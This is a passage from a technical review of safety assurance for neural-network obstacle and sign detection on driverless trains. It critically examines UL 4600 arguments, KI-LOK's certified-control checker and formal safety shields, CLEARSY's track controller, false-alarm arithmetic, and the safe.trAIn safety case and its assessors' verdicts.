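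Gleirscher and colleagues use ANSI/UL 4600 because it lets a safety case include faults that remain after imperfect training. They plan to keep the braking decision under the existing European standards and apply UL 4600 only to the perception modules. Under UL 4600, the supplier identifies the hazards that arise when no driver is present, describes the operating conditions, and shows how each stage from sensor to brake controls those hazards. Peleska and colleagues add ISO 21448, a car standard for functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation.

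UL 4600 is stricter than an ordinary accuracy test in that, as Peleska and colleagues explain, it counts a correct answer as an error if the network reached it for the wrong reason. For example, a network that recognises hats only above a face would probably miss a hat on a table. Counting correct answers of this kind as errors would raise the measured miss rate above 4%.

The standard contains no numerical target, so the team takes 10⁻⁷ from elsewhere, reasoning that a freight train carries few people who could die in a collision. They accept that this reasoning may fail for dangerous goods, and would keep a driver on board those trains. They also borrow a rule from EN 50129 that a three-module system need not detect triple faults if each module fails rarely enough. This is inconsistent, because the triple fault that matters here is a recognition error shared by all three modules, a kind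 of error they have just placed outside that standard's scope.

A European assessor would not have to accept the UL 4600 argument, and the team does not claim that any assessor has accepted it. Haxthausen and colleagues called their evaluation a thought experiment and wrote that no available sensing technology is precise and reliable enough to use alone for obstacle detection. Peleska and colleagues repeat this statement in the same report where they conclude that cameras alone could be adequate.

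The study excludes high-speed passenger trains because the researchers found no reliable figures for camera-based detection above 120 km/h. But the same problem may affect freight trains below that speed. If a heavy freight train travelling at 80 km/h can stop within 700 m, it needs nearly 1,600 m at 120 km/h with the same braking. At that distance, a person on the track would be two or three pixels wide in the image from each of the six cameras.

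## KI-LOK: checking perception and control while the train runs

A supplier that cannot prove a network correct, or show that several detectors fail independently, can still check each of the network's outputs while the train is running. The German project KI-LOK tried this between April 2021 and September 2024. Its test case, supplied by Hitachi Rail (formerly Thales), was a freight locomotive in a shunting yard, where trackside signs indicate when the driver must stop. Computer scientists at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf built two layers of protection. The first is a program that checks each sign the network detects, and the second is a formal model that blocks unsafe movements.

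They chose this design partly because they had ruled out alternatives. According to *KI-LOK*, another of the project's reports, the partners had considered formal methods and coverage measures for the networks themselves and found them ineffective. Leuschel, Gruteser and Roßbach (2024) write in *KI-LOK Prüfverfahren für KI-basierte Komponenten im Eisenbahnbetrieb* that nobody can describe correct obstacle detection mathematically. The Düsseldorf team therefore applied formal methods only to the parts around the network, including the decision to brake.

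### Checking the shape of a sign

The sign checker follows an architecture called certified control, which Jackson and colleagues proposed in 2021 for self-driving cars. The network must output a certificate with every answer, containing the evidence that a simpler program needs to check the answer. Engineers then have to verify only the simpler program.

Roßbach and Leuschel (2025), in *Certified control for train sign classification*, apply this idea to three German shunting signs. Sh0 means stop, while Sh1 and Wn7 allow the train to pass. Each sign shows two half-discs, and only their angle differs. The certificate contains the camera picture, the name of the sign and the box around it. The checker then works in five steps:

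1. Cut out the box, scale it to 206 by 206 pixels and convert it to grey.
2. Trace the outlines in it and discard those that are too small or too large.
3. Fit a straight line through each remaining outline and measure its angle to the horizontal.
4. Look for two outlines that do not overlap and whose areas and angles each differ by at most 20%.
5. Accept the sign if the angle is within 18 degrees of the expected one, which is 0 degrees for Sh0, 45 for Sh1 and 90 for Wn7.

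The checker does not use colour, because the first step removes it. The accepted angles do not overlap, so a stop sign would have to appear tilted by at least 27 degrees before the checker could accept it as Sh1.

The published rules have two flaws. The tolerance in step 4 is a percentage, so it almost vanishes for a horizontal sign, which makes the rules as written strictest for the stop sign. If one half-disc measures 45 degrees, the other may measure 36 to 54, but if one measures 2 degrees, the other must measure between 1.6 and 2.4. The size rule in step 2 compares an area with a length. Taken literally, it would accept only outlines of about 21 to 62 pixels, but a half-disc that fills its part of the box covers thousands, so the program presumably does something else. Roßbach and Leuschel plan to prove that the program follows its specification, but such a proof would not reveal mistakes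 in the specification.

To test the checker, the researchers distorted a few images of signs with noise, blur and changes in brightness, then pasted them into frames from cab videos. This produced 45,472 pictures containing 74,935 signs. They ran three versions of the YOLOv8 detector on the pictures and used the checker to assess every detection.

| Size of detector | Correct detections accepted | False detections accepted |
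|---|---|---|
| 3.2 million parameters | 32,902 of 40,563 (81%) | 1 of 17,440 |
| 11.2 million parameters | 39,843 of 49,052 (81%) | 1 of 3,044 |
| 25.9 million parameters | 37,793 of 41,598 (91%) | 0 of 10,135 |

The checker stopped all but 2 of 30,619 false detections. *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification* (Roßbach and Leuschel, 2023) reports that an earlier version, tested on other generated pictures, let through 5 of 14,086. Even if the pictures were independent, 2 errors in 30,619 would mean that the true rate could be as high as about one in 4,900, at 95% confidence. The pictures are not fully independent, because they all come from a few sign images.

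The checker also rejects 9 to 19% of correct detections. The published figures understate this loss. For the smallest detector, Roßbach and Leuschel report that recall falls from 71% to 66%, but their total leaves out signs that the detector reported wrongly or the checker rejected. Of all 74,935 signs, the share correctly reported falls from 54% to 44%. These detectors were deliberately exposed to difficult pictures, so the absolute values would probably be better on a real locomotive.

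Speed is not a problem, since one check takes about 0.7 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor, compared with 2 to 8 milliseconds for the detector. But the prototype relies on a standard image-processing library that nobody has formally verified, so the small trusted program is not yet as trustworthy as the architecture requires.

If the checker rejects a correct Sh1, the locomotive waits unnecessarily, but if it rejects a correct Sh0, the locomotive may drive past a stop sign.

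### A formal model of the yard

The second layer is a model of the yard in the B method, a mathematical language that railway engineers have used for more than 25 years to develop safety software. The modeller describes the state of the system, the events that can change it and the conditions that must always hold. In KI-LOK, the state includes the positions of the locomotive, points, signals and obstacles. The model represents perception only as a set of possible events, such as detecting a signal correctly, misreading it or missing it.

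A tool called ProB can then search through every state that the events can produce. The team checked, among other properties, that the locomotive never gets into a dangerous situation, provided that it moves only when the control system has decided it should and has correctly detected all signals, points, obstacles and the course of the track. ProB confirmed this for reduced versions of the model, for example with the signal positions known in advance. The full model had too many states to search. Twenty signals and points with two positions each have about a million combinations, not counting the locomotive's movements.

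Such a proof shows that the control logic is sound if perception is perfect. To find out what happens when perception makes errors, the team first simulated the yard with guessed error probabilities, entered by hand. They then used a real detector instead.

### What the real detector did in the model

The experiments in *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* ran as a loop. The formal model determined where the locomotive was and what the next signal showed. A program picked a random video frame that matched this situation and gave it to the YOLOv8 detector. The detector's output, with or without the sign checker, triggered the corresponding event in the model. The locomotive then moved with a probability of 75%; otherwise, something in the yard changed, such as a signal.

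The team also added a safety shield, a set of rules that overrides the rest of the system to block unsafe actions. The shield had a map of the signals. It ignored signs reported anywhere else and stopped the locomotive if the detector found no sign where the map showed one. The researchers ran 500 simulations of each combination.

| Protection | Safe distance travelled, in model units | Runs without a dangerous situation | False detections passed on |
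|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 100% | 500 |
| Sign checker | 221.2 | 63.2% | 0 |
| Shield | 247.8 | 82.8% | 20,611 |
| Shield, and checker for permission signs only | 247.0 | 80.4% | 20,993 |
| Shield and full checker | 216.8 | 63.0% | 0 |

The perfect score in the first row is meaningless because, in every run, the detector soon reported a stop sign that did not exist, and the locomotive stopped before it reached a real one. Either the checker or the shield was enough to get it moving again, because the checker rejected the false detections and the shield ignored them.

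Adding the full checker to the shield made the system less safe. In replays of the runs, the locomotive sometimes recognised a permission signal correctly, and the signal then changed back to stop. The shield no longer intervened, because the locomotive had already detected a sign at that position. If the checker then rejected the new stop sign, the locomotive drove past it. The checker also rejected more correct stop signs than expected, possibly because of the strict angle rule for horizontal signs.

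Leaving stop signs unchecked recovered nearly all the lost safety. The remaining difference, between 82.8% and 80.4%, is small enough to be chance in 500 runs. In the published results, 63% of runs with the checker were safe, with or without the shield. These results don't show the benefit that Leuschel and colleagues describe in the final report, where they write that the shield softens the effect of the checker's wrong rejections.

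A better shield would treat every signal on the map as a stop signal unless the detector has just reported a permission sign and the checker has accepted it. A rejection could then only make the locomotive wait. Roßbach and Leuschel mention a similar measure for signs the detector misses, which is to assume a stop sign wherever the map shows a signal.

Even the best configuration in which the train moved was dangerous in about one run in six. This rate does not predict how a real locomotive would perform, because the team had trained the detector partly to produce errors for the other layers to catch. The pictures were also single frames in random order, and the model placed every detected sign at the same distance. A realistic test needs a simulator in which the picture changes as the train moves and the signals switch. *Towards Virtual Testing of Perception in the Railway Domain* presents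 a concept for such a test environment, but the KI-LOK team had only a commercial train simulator that was hard to connect to a formal model.

### Shields for control networks

A shield is better suited to a control network, which needs few inputs and has a main safety rule that is easy to write down: the train must always be able to stop within the distance known to be clear. With speed v, brake build-up time t, deceleration b and clear distance d, this means

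v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d

Ten times a second, the shield would calculate the position and speed the train would reach by the next decision if it obeyed the network's command. If the train could still stop in time from there, the shield would let the command through. Otherwise it would apply the brakes. A train that starts with enough room to stop would therefore always keep enough room, whatever the network commands. This depends on the brakes performing as assumed and on d being correct.

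ETCS applies the same rule to stopping points from the signalling system, but a shield against collisions has to take d from perception. With t = 3.5 seconds and b = 0.7 m/s², a clear distance of 300 m allows a speed of about 65 km/h. If perception reports 300 m when a car is standing 200 m ahead, the train will hit the car at about 43 km/h. Neither a shield that enforces its rule perfectly nor a proof about the control network would prevent this collision.

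Engineers can either verify the control network or enclose it in a shield. The five-input aircraft networks in the verification competition show that complete proofs are possible at this size. A shield stays valid when developers retrain the network, but it does not make a bad controller useful, since a network that keeps outputting excessive speeds would cause constant braking.

KI-LOK's experience with learned controllers comes from other vehicles. Leuschel and colleagues report tests with agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from a score called the reward. One agent drove a car on a simulated motorway, and others controlled a swarm of drones. A shield greatly reduced the number of dangerous situations on the motorway, and the tests exposed weaknesses in the reward and the shield, which the team then corrected. But a train needs much more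 distance to brake than a car, so its shield has to intervene much earlier and needs perception that reaches much further ahead.

A formal model can react quickly enough to check perception and control while a train runs. *Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (Lecomte and Germain, 2026) cites a demonstration in which ProB ran a B model that controlled real trains and responded to each event in 0.03 to 0.14 seconds. At 120 km/h, a train travels 1 to 5 m in that time.

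For more complicated controllers, researchers sometimes train a second network to provide a safety certificate. One kind of certificate is a barrier function, which assigns a number to every state of the vehicle so that no permitted movement leads from the safe numbers to the unsafe ones. Proving this for all states in advance can take too long. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check the certificate during operation, only for the region the system could soon enter, and without access to the controller. A train moves along one line and its braking is well understood, so engineers can write its barrier function by hand as the clear distance minus the stopping distance.

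### Why the sign checker does not carry over to obstacles

A short program can test for two half-discs at the right angle because railways make signs to a drawing. The program would have no such design to check against for a person, a fallen tree or a load that has dropped off a lorry. Leuschel and colleagues consider the method unpromising even for other kinds of sign. They did apply it to the course of the track, which also has a regular geometry, using a program that calculates the direction of the curve from the network's output to catch wrong answers.

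A rule for what a person looks like would not solve the main problem of missed obstacles, because when the network fails to detect a child on the track, it produces no certificate for the checker to reject. The checker could reject false reports of obstacles, but those cause delays rather than collisions, and if it rejected a correct report, it would hide a real obstacle.

The network would instead have to supply evidence that the track is clear. According to Leuschel and colleagues, the original work on certified control included a lidar checker for driving in snow, which determined only whether something large was in the way, without classifying it. On a railway, the network could pass on a set of laser reflections that it attributes to the track bed. A checker would confirm that they lie at ground level and leave no gap large enough to hide a person. Lidar's range of under 300 m would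 limit this approach to speeds of up to about 65 km/h at the braking values above.

### CLEARSY's controller for a clear track

*New Methods for Safety Demonstrations* (Henon, 2025) describes a camera-based prototype that the French company CLEARSY built on the same principle for the International Union of Railways (UIC). A neural network proposes the path of the free track from one camera's image. A conventional program, the safety controller, then searches a second camera's image for the edges of the rails along the proposed path, and checks that they are parallel, 1,435 mm apart and no more curved or steep than a railway can be. It uses the end of the accepted path to calculate the free distance. If the check fails, the free distance is zero.

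The work is easy to divide this way because finding a track in a picture is hard, but checking a proposed track takes only simple geometry. Henon recommends the method for problems that are "easy to be verified rather than to be solved". CLEARSY trained the network on 650 pictures from a train simulation game and reported an accuracy of about 90%. The safety argument does not depend on this accuracy, since a bad proposal should only lead to a rejection.

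The argument starts from the property that the reported distance must always be shorter than the actual free distance. CLEARSY breaks this down into four claims: the geometrical formulas are right, the program implements them without mistakes, the computer runs the program safely, and every path that the controller accepts is free. Lecomte (2025) reports in *Formal Development of a Safety Controller for Machine Learning Outputs* that CLEARSY developed the controller in the B method and runs it on a computer built for safety functions. Formal proof can support the claims about the formulas and the program.

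A controller that examines only the lines of the rails cannot establish that an accepted path is free. Henon argues that it is, because nothing except a free track can look like two parallel lines 1,435 mm apart. But a person half a metre wide, standing midway between the rails 300 m ahead, covers neither rail at that point. Because the rails converge in the picture, the person would hide them from a camera in the middle of the cab only from about 860 m onwards. A camera more than about 2.6 m above the rails would see that stretch over the person's head, so both rails would look unbroken and the controller would accept the path. It would also accept the path if someone were standing just outside one rail, where the side of the train would hit them.

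The network might end its path at the person's feet, but the safety argument is supposed to hold whatever the network does. CLEARSY could extend the controller to check the surface between and beside the rails, but this is harder because ballast, sleepers, snow and level crossings all look different. The prototype does detect obstacles that cover a rail, such as a car or a large fallen tree.

Measurements are also less precise at long distances. At 800 m, the rails are about 14 pixels apart in the camera image described earlier, so a one-pixel error changes the measured gauge by about 7%. Henon acknowledges that the prototype measures distance poorly because its cameras have no zoom, and calls it a proof of concept rather than a product. Lecomte adds that the work does not address the full certification process.

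CLEARSY's *How can Artificial Intelligence and railway safety be reconciled?* (2026) nevertheless claims that safety relies solely on the controller and that the approach meets the highest safety standards. That would be true only if the controller tested for every relevant obstacle. CLEARSY's *Artificial Intelligence and safety* (2025) announced that UIC would soon publish a recommendation based on the study.

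### Unfamiliar images, maps and redundant channels

Other monitors look for signs that the network is working outside the conditions it was trained for, rather than checking individual outputs. An out-of-distribution detector typically compares the features a network calculates from a new image with those of familiar images. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, contributed a detector called PROWL to the safe.trAIn project. PROWL flags objects that do not belong to the operational design domain, and developers do not need labelled examples of those objects.

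The monitor helps with objects that nobody listed in advance, such as a sofa on the track. It helps less with a person five pixels wide, who barely changes the features of the picture. In the most dangerous case, the network overlooks an ordinary pedestrian in ordinary weather, and the monitor can miss the error because nothing in the picture is unfamiliar. It can also raise a false alarm, for example at a freshly painted bridge that is new to the network but harmless.

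A map provides an independent check on objects that do not move. The safe.trAIn (2025) design for GoA3 and GoA4 includes a digital map alongside the perception system. KI-LOK's shield used its map to detect missing signals, and a train on an open line could do the same with signal posts, bridges and platforms. If the map has a signal post 300 m ahead and the network does not detect it, the camera may be dirty or blinded by the sun, and the train should slow down. Detecting the post does not mean that the network would also have detected a person there, and the map does not include new obstacles such as a recently fallen tree.

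SAFEXPLAIN's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023) outlines a railway design that combines deep learning with conventional safety software. IKERLAN, a Spanish research centre, leads this part of the European project. Redundant channels would detect people and obstacles on the track and in the doorways, and explanation methods would help diagnose faults during operation. The engineers planned to simulate the algorithms' inputs and outputs instead of buying expensive equipment. The page describes only plans and gives no evidence of how well the design works.

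Doorways are a sensible place to start because the train is standing still, the camera is a few metres from the passenger, and the safe reaction is to keep the doors open. A false alarm there delays the train by a few seconds, whereas at 120 km/h it can trigger an emergency stop.

### How many false alarms a train can tolerate

A monitor that makes ten decisions a second with a false alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would cause 3.6 needless reactions an hour, even though that rate would be excellent for most image recognition tasks.

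| False alarms per decision | Needless reactions per hour | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 1,800 | 2 seconds |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 17 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.036 | 28 hours |
| 1 in 36 million | 0.001 | 1,000 hours |

The first row is a realistic starting point, because researchers often compare out-of-distribution detectors at a threshold that lets 95% of normal pictures pass. A detector that does well in such a comparison may therefore be far from usable on a train. Five monitors with independent errors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, would cause 18 needless reactions an hour.

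Real obstacles are far rarer than false alarms. If a train meets a dangerous obstacle every 1,000 hours, a monitor that raises 3.6 false alarms an hour will raise 3,600 for each justified one. Remote operators who had to confirm every alarm would soon expect each one to be false, and might dismiss a real one.

Waiting for several alarms in a row helps only if the errors are brief. If false alarms were independent, requiring two in a row would reduce them from 3.6 an hour to one in about 2,800 hours. But a shadow that causes a false alarm in one picture is usually still there in the next. Suppose that a false alarm continues into the next picture nine times out of ten. The 3.6 false alarms an hour then come in runs averaging ten, with one run every 2.8 hours. Requiring ten in a row, which takes about a second, would still leave one needless reaction every seven hours.

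Designers can also make the reaction milder. An alarm about an unfamiliar scene could slow the train until it can stop within the distance that another sensor confirms is clear, and only a confirmed obstacle would trigger the emergency brake. This keeps the train moving, but on a busy line frequent slowing also delays the trains behind.

False alarms are easy to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor causes no more than one needless reaction per 1,000 hours, a railway needs about 3,000 hours of running without one, roughly a year's service for one train. Because the test requires clear track, a supplier can collect the evidence on ordinary journeys, with a driver in the cab and the monitor disconnected from the brakes.

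## The safe.trAIn project: building a safety case for a regional train

Tests, redundant channels and monitors each provide part of the evidence that a network is safe, but a supplier has to combine this evidence into an argument that an assessor can follow. The German project safe.trAIn tried to do this for a driverless regional train between January 2022 and March 2025. Siemens led the consortium of 16 organisations, which included three TÜV testing companies. The consortium built a prototype that detects people and large objects on the track, and wrote an example safety case for it. The prototype was meant to miss at most 1% of obstacles, which the project classed as SIL 2.

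Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß write in *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug*, the final report from Siemens Mobility, that the partners wanted the safety case only to make the procedure clear, not to be complete. Test runs on working lines are difficult and expensive, so the project relied on a "virtual test field", a simulated environment that uses recorded and synthetic data.

### The five pillars

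The safety argument has five parts, which the project calls pillars:

1. a development process adapted to machine learning
2. redundancy between different kinds of sensor and detector
3. an understanding of why the system gives its answers
4. tests with real and simulated data
5. monitoring in service, including out-of-distribution detection

Zeller explains that strength in one pillar can compensate for weakness in another. This is reasonable, but the project has no rule for how much compensation is enough.

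For the second pillar, the design combines cameras with lidar, and AI detectors with conventional ones. For some decisions a report from one sensor is enough, which reduces misses, and for others several sensors must agree, which reduces false alarms. In the prototype, however, all the detectors that Meller and colleagues list for the track, people and large objects use AI. Röhrig and Walter, who assessed the safety case for TÜV Rheinland, confirm that the project considered dissimilar channels but did not implement them. They also found it unclear whether combining the components improved detection.

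The third pillar relies on explanation methods. One produces a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influenced the network's output. Engineers then measure how well the marked area overlaps with the real track. Another method tests whether the network has learned a concept that people would recognise, such as "vehicle on the rails" or "person on the rails". In one example, both concepts received identical scores for the class "obstacle". Zeller interprets this as a sign that the network was responding to something common to both scenes. If that was the rails or the background, the network could classify these pictures correctly and still fail to recognise a person elsewhere. The method can therefore reveal a problem that accuracy figures don't show, but Zeller notes that there are no clear guidelines for interpreting the scores. Röhrig and Walter similarly object that interpreting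 saliency maps is highly subjective.

### The list of 22 concerns

The first pillar includes the project's best-known result, the "landscape of AI safety concerns". A concern is a weakness specific to AI that could make a system less safe, such as wrong labels in the training data. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, describe a procedure with four steps:

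1. Choose the concerns that apply to the system, starting from published lists.
2. Split each concern into sub-goals for the particular use.
3. Give each sub-goal a verifiable requirement, which is a statement that evidence can show to be true or false.
4. Measure whether the system meets the requirement, and if it does not, correct the problem and measure again.

The project identified 22 concerns. Zeller and Schnitzer (2025), in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, report what happened to each of them.

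| Outcome | Concerns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements and tests available | Biased data, inaccurate labels, insufficient data representation, inappropriate data splitting, over- and underfitting, lack of explainability, lack of robustness | Data quality measures, training curves, performance, robustness and explainability tests |
| Reviews and documents available | Inadequate ODD, inadequate performance requirements, insufficient documentation, lack of transparency, untrustworthy data sources, missing data understanding, poor model design | Records of decisions, expert reviews, user manual |
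| Engineering practice and system tests available | Integration issues, hardware issues, operational data issues | Established software methods, tests on the target computer, field tests |
| Mitigation not demonstrated | Problems with synthetic data, unreliability in corner cases, uncertainty, data drift | None sufficient |
| Judged irrelevant | Concept drift | An argument that obstacles will not change significantly |

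Zeller and Schnitzer consider suitable methods available for 17 of the concerns. Four remained open, and the project dismissed one. The prototype has not necessarily passed tests for all 17, however. For example, field tests are the proposed method for addressing operational data issues, but the project tested mainly in simulation.

### Following one concern: lack of robustness

Schnitzer and colleagues analyze this concern for the track detector, a network that classifies each pixel of a camera image as track or not track. Because "lack of robustness" is too broad to test, they split it into three sub-goals.

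| Sub-goal | Verifiable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness against deliberate attacks is not relevant to this use | Experts in safety, AI and railways approve the argument for this | A written argument |
| The detector copes with the difficult conditions in the ODD | Its score reaches a set threshold in every condition | Tests on altered pictures |
| The detector has no unknown weaknesses | Its score reaches a threshold on pictures from a search for new weaknesses | "Counterfactual analysis" |

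The argument for the first sub-goal is that an attacker is very unlikely to manipulate images to mislead the train, and that researchers still dispute the benefit of testing for such attacks. Someone who wants to cause an accident has simpler means, such as putting a heavy object on the rails. But Meller and colleagues list robustness against attacks among the requirements for AI in railways, so the project's own documents are inconsistent on this point.

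The second sub-goal covers sensor noise, bad light, dirt or drops on the lens, bad weather, partly hidden objects and geometrical changes to the picture. For each condition i, testers create a set of pictures Dᵢ and check that

score(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ

where vᵢ is the threshold for that condition. Strong results in sunshine therefore cannot make up for failure in fog. The suggested score is the intersection over union (IoU) between the track that the network marks and the real track.

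This score is a poor choice for a train because nearby track dominates the image. On straight, level track, the track's width in the image and its remaining height up to the horizon are both inversely proportional to distance. If the visible track begins 20 m ahead, only 1% of its pixels show track more than 200 m away. A network that missed all track beyond 200 m could still score 0.99. Separate thresholds for each distance would solve this. Schnitzer and colleagues present their example measures mainly to illustrate the method and do not claim that they are sufficient.

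Real pictures of all these conditions are scarce, so testers make them by altering ordinary ones, for example by changing the brightness and contrast. They must also show that the altered pictures are realistic, which is part of the synthetic data concern that the project could not resolve. The robustness evidence is therefore weaker than it appears in the table of outcomes.

### Where experts set the threshold

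The method turns vague concerns into requirements that a system either meets or fails, but the result depends on the threshold. Schnitzer and colleagues leave the choice of threshold to a team of railway, safety and AI experts, who consider how likely each condition is and how serious its effects would be. For design decisions that nobody can measure, they suggest approval by a set number of independent experts.

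Expert judgement is necessary because a component's score does not translate directly into danger to people. Nobody can calculate from the 1% target whether the track detector needs an IoU of 0.8 or 0.9 in rain. The answer depends on which pixels are wrong and whether another component detects the error. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that the effect of some concerns on the whole system may be impossible to determine clearly. Röhrig and Walter were not convinced by some parts of the example case, including its choice of acceptance criteria and thresholds.

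A supplier could reduce this weakness by fixing the thresholds before testing and then simulating the whole train with the errors they permit. If a track detector with an IoU of 0.8 made the system assign people to the wrong track, the threshold would be too low.

### Evidence from each stage of development

Railway suppliers traditionally update software months or years apart because each new assessment takes a long time. A perception network will probably need more frequent changes, as its developers discover errors or the train's surroundings change. *Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes a continuous process that links the development of the train, the network and the safety case.

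| Stage | Evidence for the safety case |
|---|---|
| Data preparation | Checks of labels, data quality and coverage of the ODD |
| Training and verification of the network | Training curves, accuracy, robustness and explainability results |
| Virtual test field | Results for the combined software in simulated scenarios |
| Tests with the real computer and sensors | Results and response times on the train's hardware |
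| Field test | Results in "shadow mode", without control of the train, and later with control |
| Operation | Monitoring results and records of new situations |

The first stage includes detailed requirements for labeling. One person may mark only the metal rails while another marks the whole track, and a network trained on both sets would learn from inconsistent labels. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore require written guidelines, a knowledge test for the people who label, and manual checks of a set share of the labels. They also propose training the same network twice, once with accurate labels and once with deliberately altered ones, to measure how much label errors affect the network.

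The evidence goes into a diagram in goal structuring notation, which splits a safety claim into smaller claims until each one rests on a document or test result. According to Meller and colleagues, the software automatically updates the affected evidence when developers change the network. The partners tried automatic validation reports on two components, the track detector and a module that combines camera and lidar data. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* (Engel and Ortmeier, 2025) describes another project tool, the SafAIre platform for standardised evaluation of AI models.

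This automation makes it much easier to repeat tests after retraining, but experts still have to interpret some of the data quality charts, and an independent assessor has to approve each release. In 2023, Zeller and colleagues listed as open problems how to adapt the safety case automatically when the ODD or the data change, and how to reuse earlier results when assessing a changed system.

Frequent releases also weaken statistical evidence. As calculated earlier, a detector that misses just over 1% of obstacles has slightly less than a 5% chance of passing 299 trials without a miss. If developers submit 20 such versions and test each on new trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The safety case should therefore include every failed attempt, and the assessor should demand stricter tests after many failures.

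### The four open concerns

Synthetic pictures are tempting because railways have few real pictures of accidents. Schnitzer and colleagues propose two requirements to show that they are realistic enough. The network's score on real and synthetic pictures may differ only by a set amount:

|score(real) − score(synthetic)| ≤ ε

The second requirement is that the strengths of the responses inside the network must have similar distributions for both kinds of picture. Testers record how strongly the network's units respond to each kind and compare the two distributions. This would reveal a network that reaches the same score on both kinds but processes them differently.

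Meeting the first requirement takes a lot of real data. Suppose the detector misses about 1% of people in both real and synthetic pictures. Testers would need about 3,000 independent encounters of each kind to measure the difference to within half a percentage point at 95% confidence. With 3,000 real encounters, they could test the 1% target directly. The comparison would also cover only scenes that have real pictures, while synthetic data are most useful for scenes that nobody has photographed. Zeller and Schnitzer know of no publication that sufficiently demonstrates the absence of this problem, and safe.trAIn could not demonstrate it either.

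The project lacked a method for finding corner cases, the rare and difficult situations within the ODD, and then showing that the network handles them. It would also need a reliable monitor to detect scenes missing from the training data. The two problems are related, because synthetic images are the obvious way to test rare cases.

The third open concern is uncertainty, which includes randomness in the sensor data and gaps in what the network has learned. Zeller and Schnitzer say the project did not address it, but Meller and colleagues describe it as a core principle of the architecture, in which each detector passes on a measure of its confidence. Both accounts can be true if the prototype calculated these values but nobody showed that they were reliable. If a detector reports 99% confidence but is right only 90% of the time, the rest of the system could rely too heavily on its output.

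Data drift is a gradual change in the pictures after the train enters service, for example because vegetation grows or a camera ages. A monitor would have to detect both the change and any significant loss of performance in real time. Methods exist, but the project did not apply them to its train. Loss of performance is especially hard to detect in service, because when the network misses a person, the train has no correct answer to compare the network's output with.

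### Will the obstacles change?

The project dismissed concept drift, arguing that obstacles will not change significantly and that "a human will not evolve during the lifetime of a regional train". In 2023, Zeller and colleagues had still listed detecting concept drift as a monitoring task.

The judgement is sound for the human body but less convincing for everything else the train must detect. The project's heavy obstacles include cars and trucks, whose shapes will change over a train's decades in service. People may also use new kinds of scooter, mobility aid or protective clothing. A network trained in 2025 could fail to recognise some of these.

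Strictly speaking, most of these examples are data drift, because the pictures change but the correct answer is still "obstacle". Concept drift occurs when the correct answer to the same picture changes. This could also happen, because Meller and colleagues leave it to the operator to list which objects require a reaction. If an operator decided that trains must stop for large animals, a deer that the system used to ignore would become an obstacle.

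Engineers can limit this problem by having the network classify the object and keeping the operator's list in conventional software. A new rule then requires changing the list rather than retraining the network, provided the network already recognises the object. But the new vehicles remain a problem. Dismissing concept drift is defensible only if the railway monitors data drift, which safe.trAIn left open.

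### The assessors' verdict

Röhrig and Walter concluded that the prototype did not detect obstacles well enough for its intended use and that the safety case was in many respects not yet convincing. They still considered the basic method promising, if suppliers apply it more fully and precisely. *Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, by a second assessor, TÜV NORD, similarly reports that the system did not reach the required detection range of 600 m and that the evidence was less mature than for conventional software. With the braking values used earlier, a range of 600 m would allow speeds of up to about 96 km/h.

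The two companies were not fully independent, because both were members of the consortium and TÜV Rheinland led the work on requirements for the safety case. Their criticism is still credible because it goes against the project's interest. They had to assess a reduced case that dealt mainly with AI, and Röhrig and Walter could only start late because test data were missing.

The safety case followed EN 50129 and added a "section 2½" on the uncertain behaviour of AI. This section covers dangerous faults that testers found but developers could not correct, often because changing the network would cause side effects. Disclosing these faults is useful, but someone still has to decide whether the train can run with them.

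The assessors also criticised the project for not examining whether its development tools were trustworthy enough. A network's function comes from a training program, so an error in that program can produce a faulty network without leaving any visible mistake.

Later publications have not changed this verdict. The overall project report was still unpublished in September 2025. In *VDE Schlussbericht safe.trAIn*, the final report of the engineering association VDE, Heusinger, Serifsoy and colleagues (2026) describe the results as foundations for using AI safely in driverless regional trains. The project has a successor, RemODtrAIn.

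### Other methods, and the problem of completeness

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a general method from the University of York. Its six stages are defining the scope of the argument, setting safety requirements for the network, managing data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage has its own requirements and possible methods. AMLAS starts from the hazards of the whole system and derives the evidence needed, without assuming particular weaknesses of AI, whereas the safe.trAIn list starts from those weaknesses.

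The two methods complement each other, and the safe.trAIn process borrows from AMLAS. Starting from hazards keeps the connection to possible accidents, which can be lost when working from a list of concerns. The list names technical problems that engineers using a general method would have to discover themselves. Zeller and colleagues point out that AMLAS covers only the network, not its integration into the train. Zeller and Schnitzer also cite an AMLAS safety case for a car's pedestrian detection. Its argument became huge even with a very restricted ODD, and they consider it unclear whether it was complete.

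They raise the same objection to a railway method that Roßbach and colleagues published in 2024. That method has four parts: describing the ODD, generating test cases, evaluating the AI component and monitoring it in service. It is narrower than the safe.trAIn method, which also covers matters such as labels, documentation and hardware, but easier to apply because it concentrates on one component and its tests.

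The objection applies equally to safe.trAIn. Zeller and Schnitzer accept that lists of concerns may be incomplete, and they advise adding new concerns. For example, the assessors criticised the development tools, but faulty tools are not among the 22 concerns. A supplier could therefore have met every requirement derived from the list and still missed this problem.

Even if the list were complete, addressing its concerns would not give an estimate of the probability of harm, such as how often the train would hit someone. Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge this and present the list as one part of a larger safety case.

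## AutomatedTrain and other trials: what running trains have shown

The safe.trAIn partners tested mainly in simulation. Another German project, AutomatedTrain, put obstacle detectors on real trains between July 2023 and September 2026. DB InfraGO, which runs Deutsche Bahn's tracks, led eight partners, including Siemens and Bosch, and the German economics ministry contributed about 42.6 million euros. The project aimed to have trains leave the depot, drive to their first platform and return to park without a driver.

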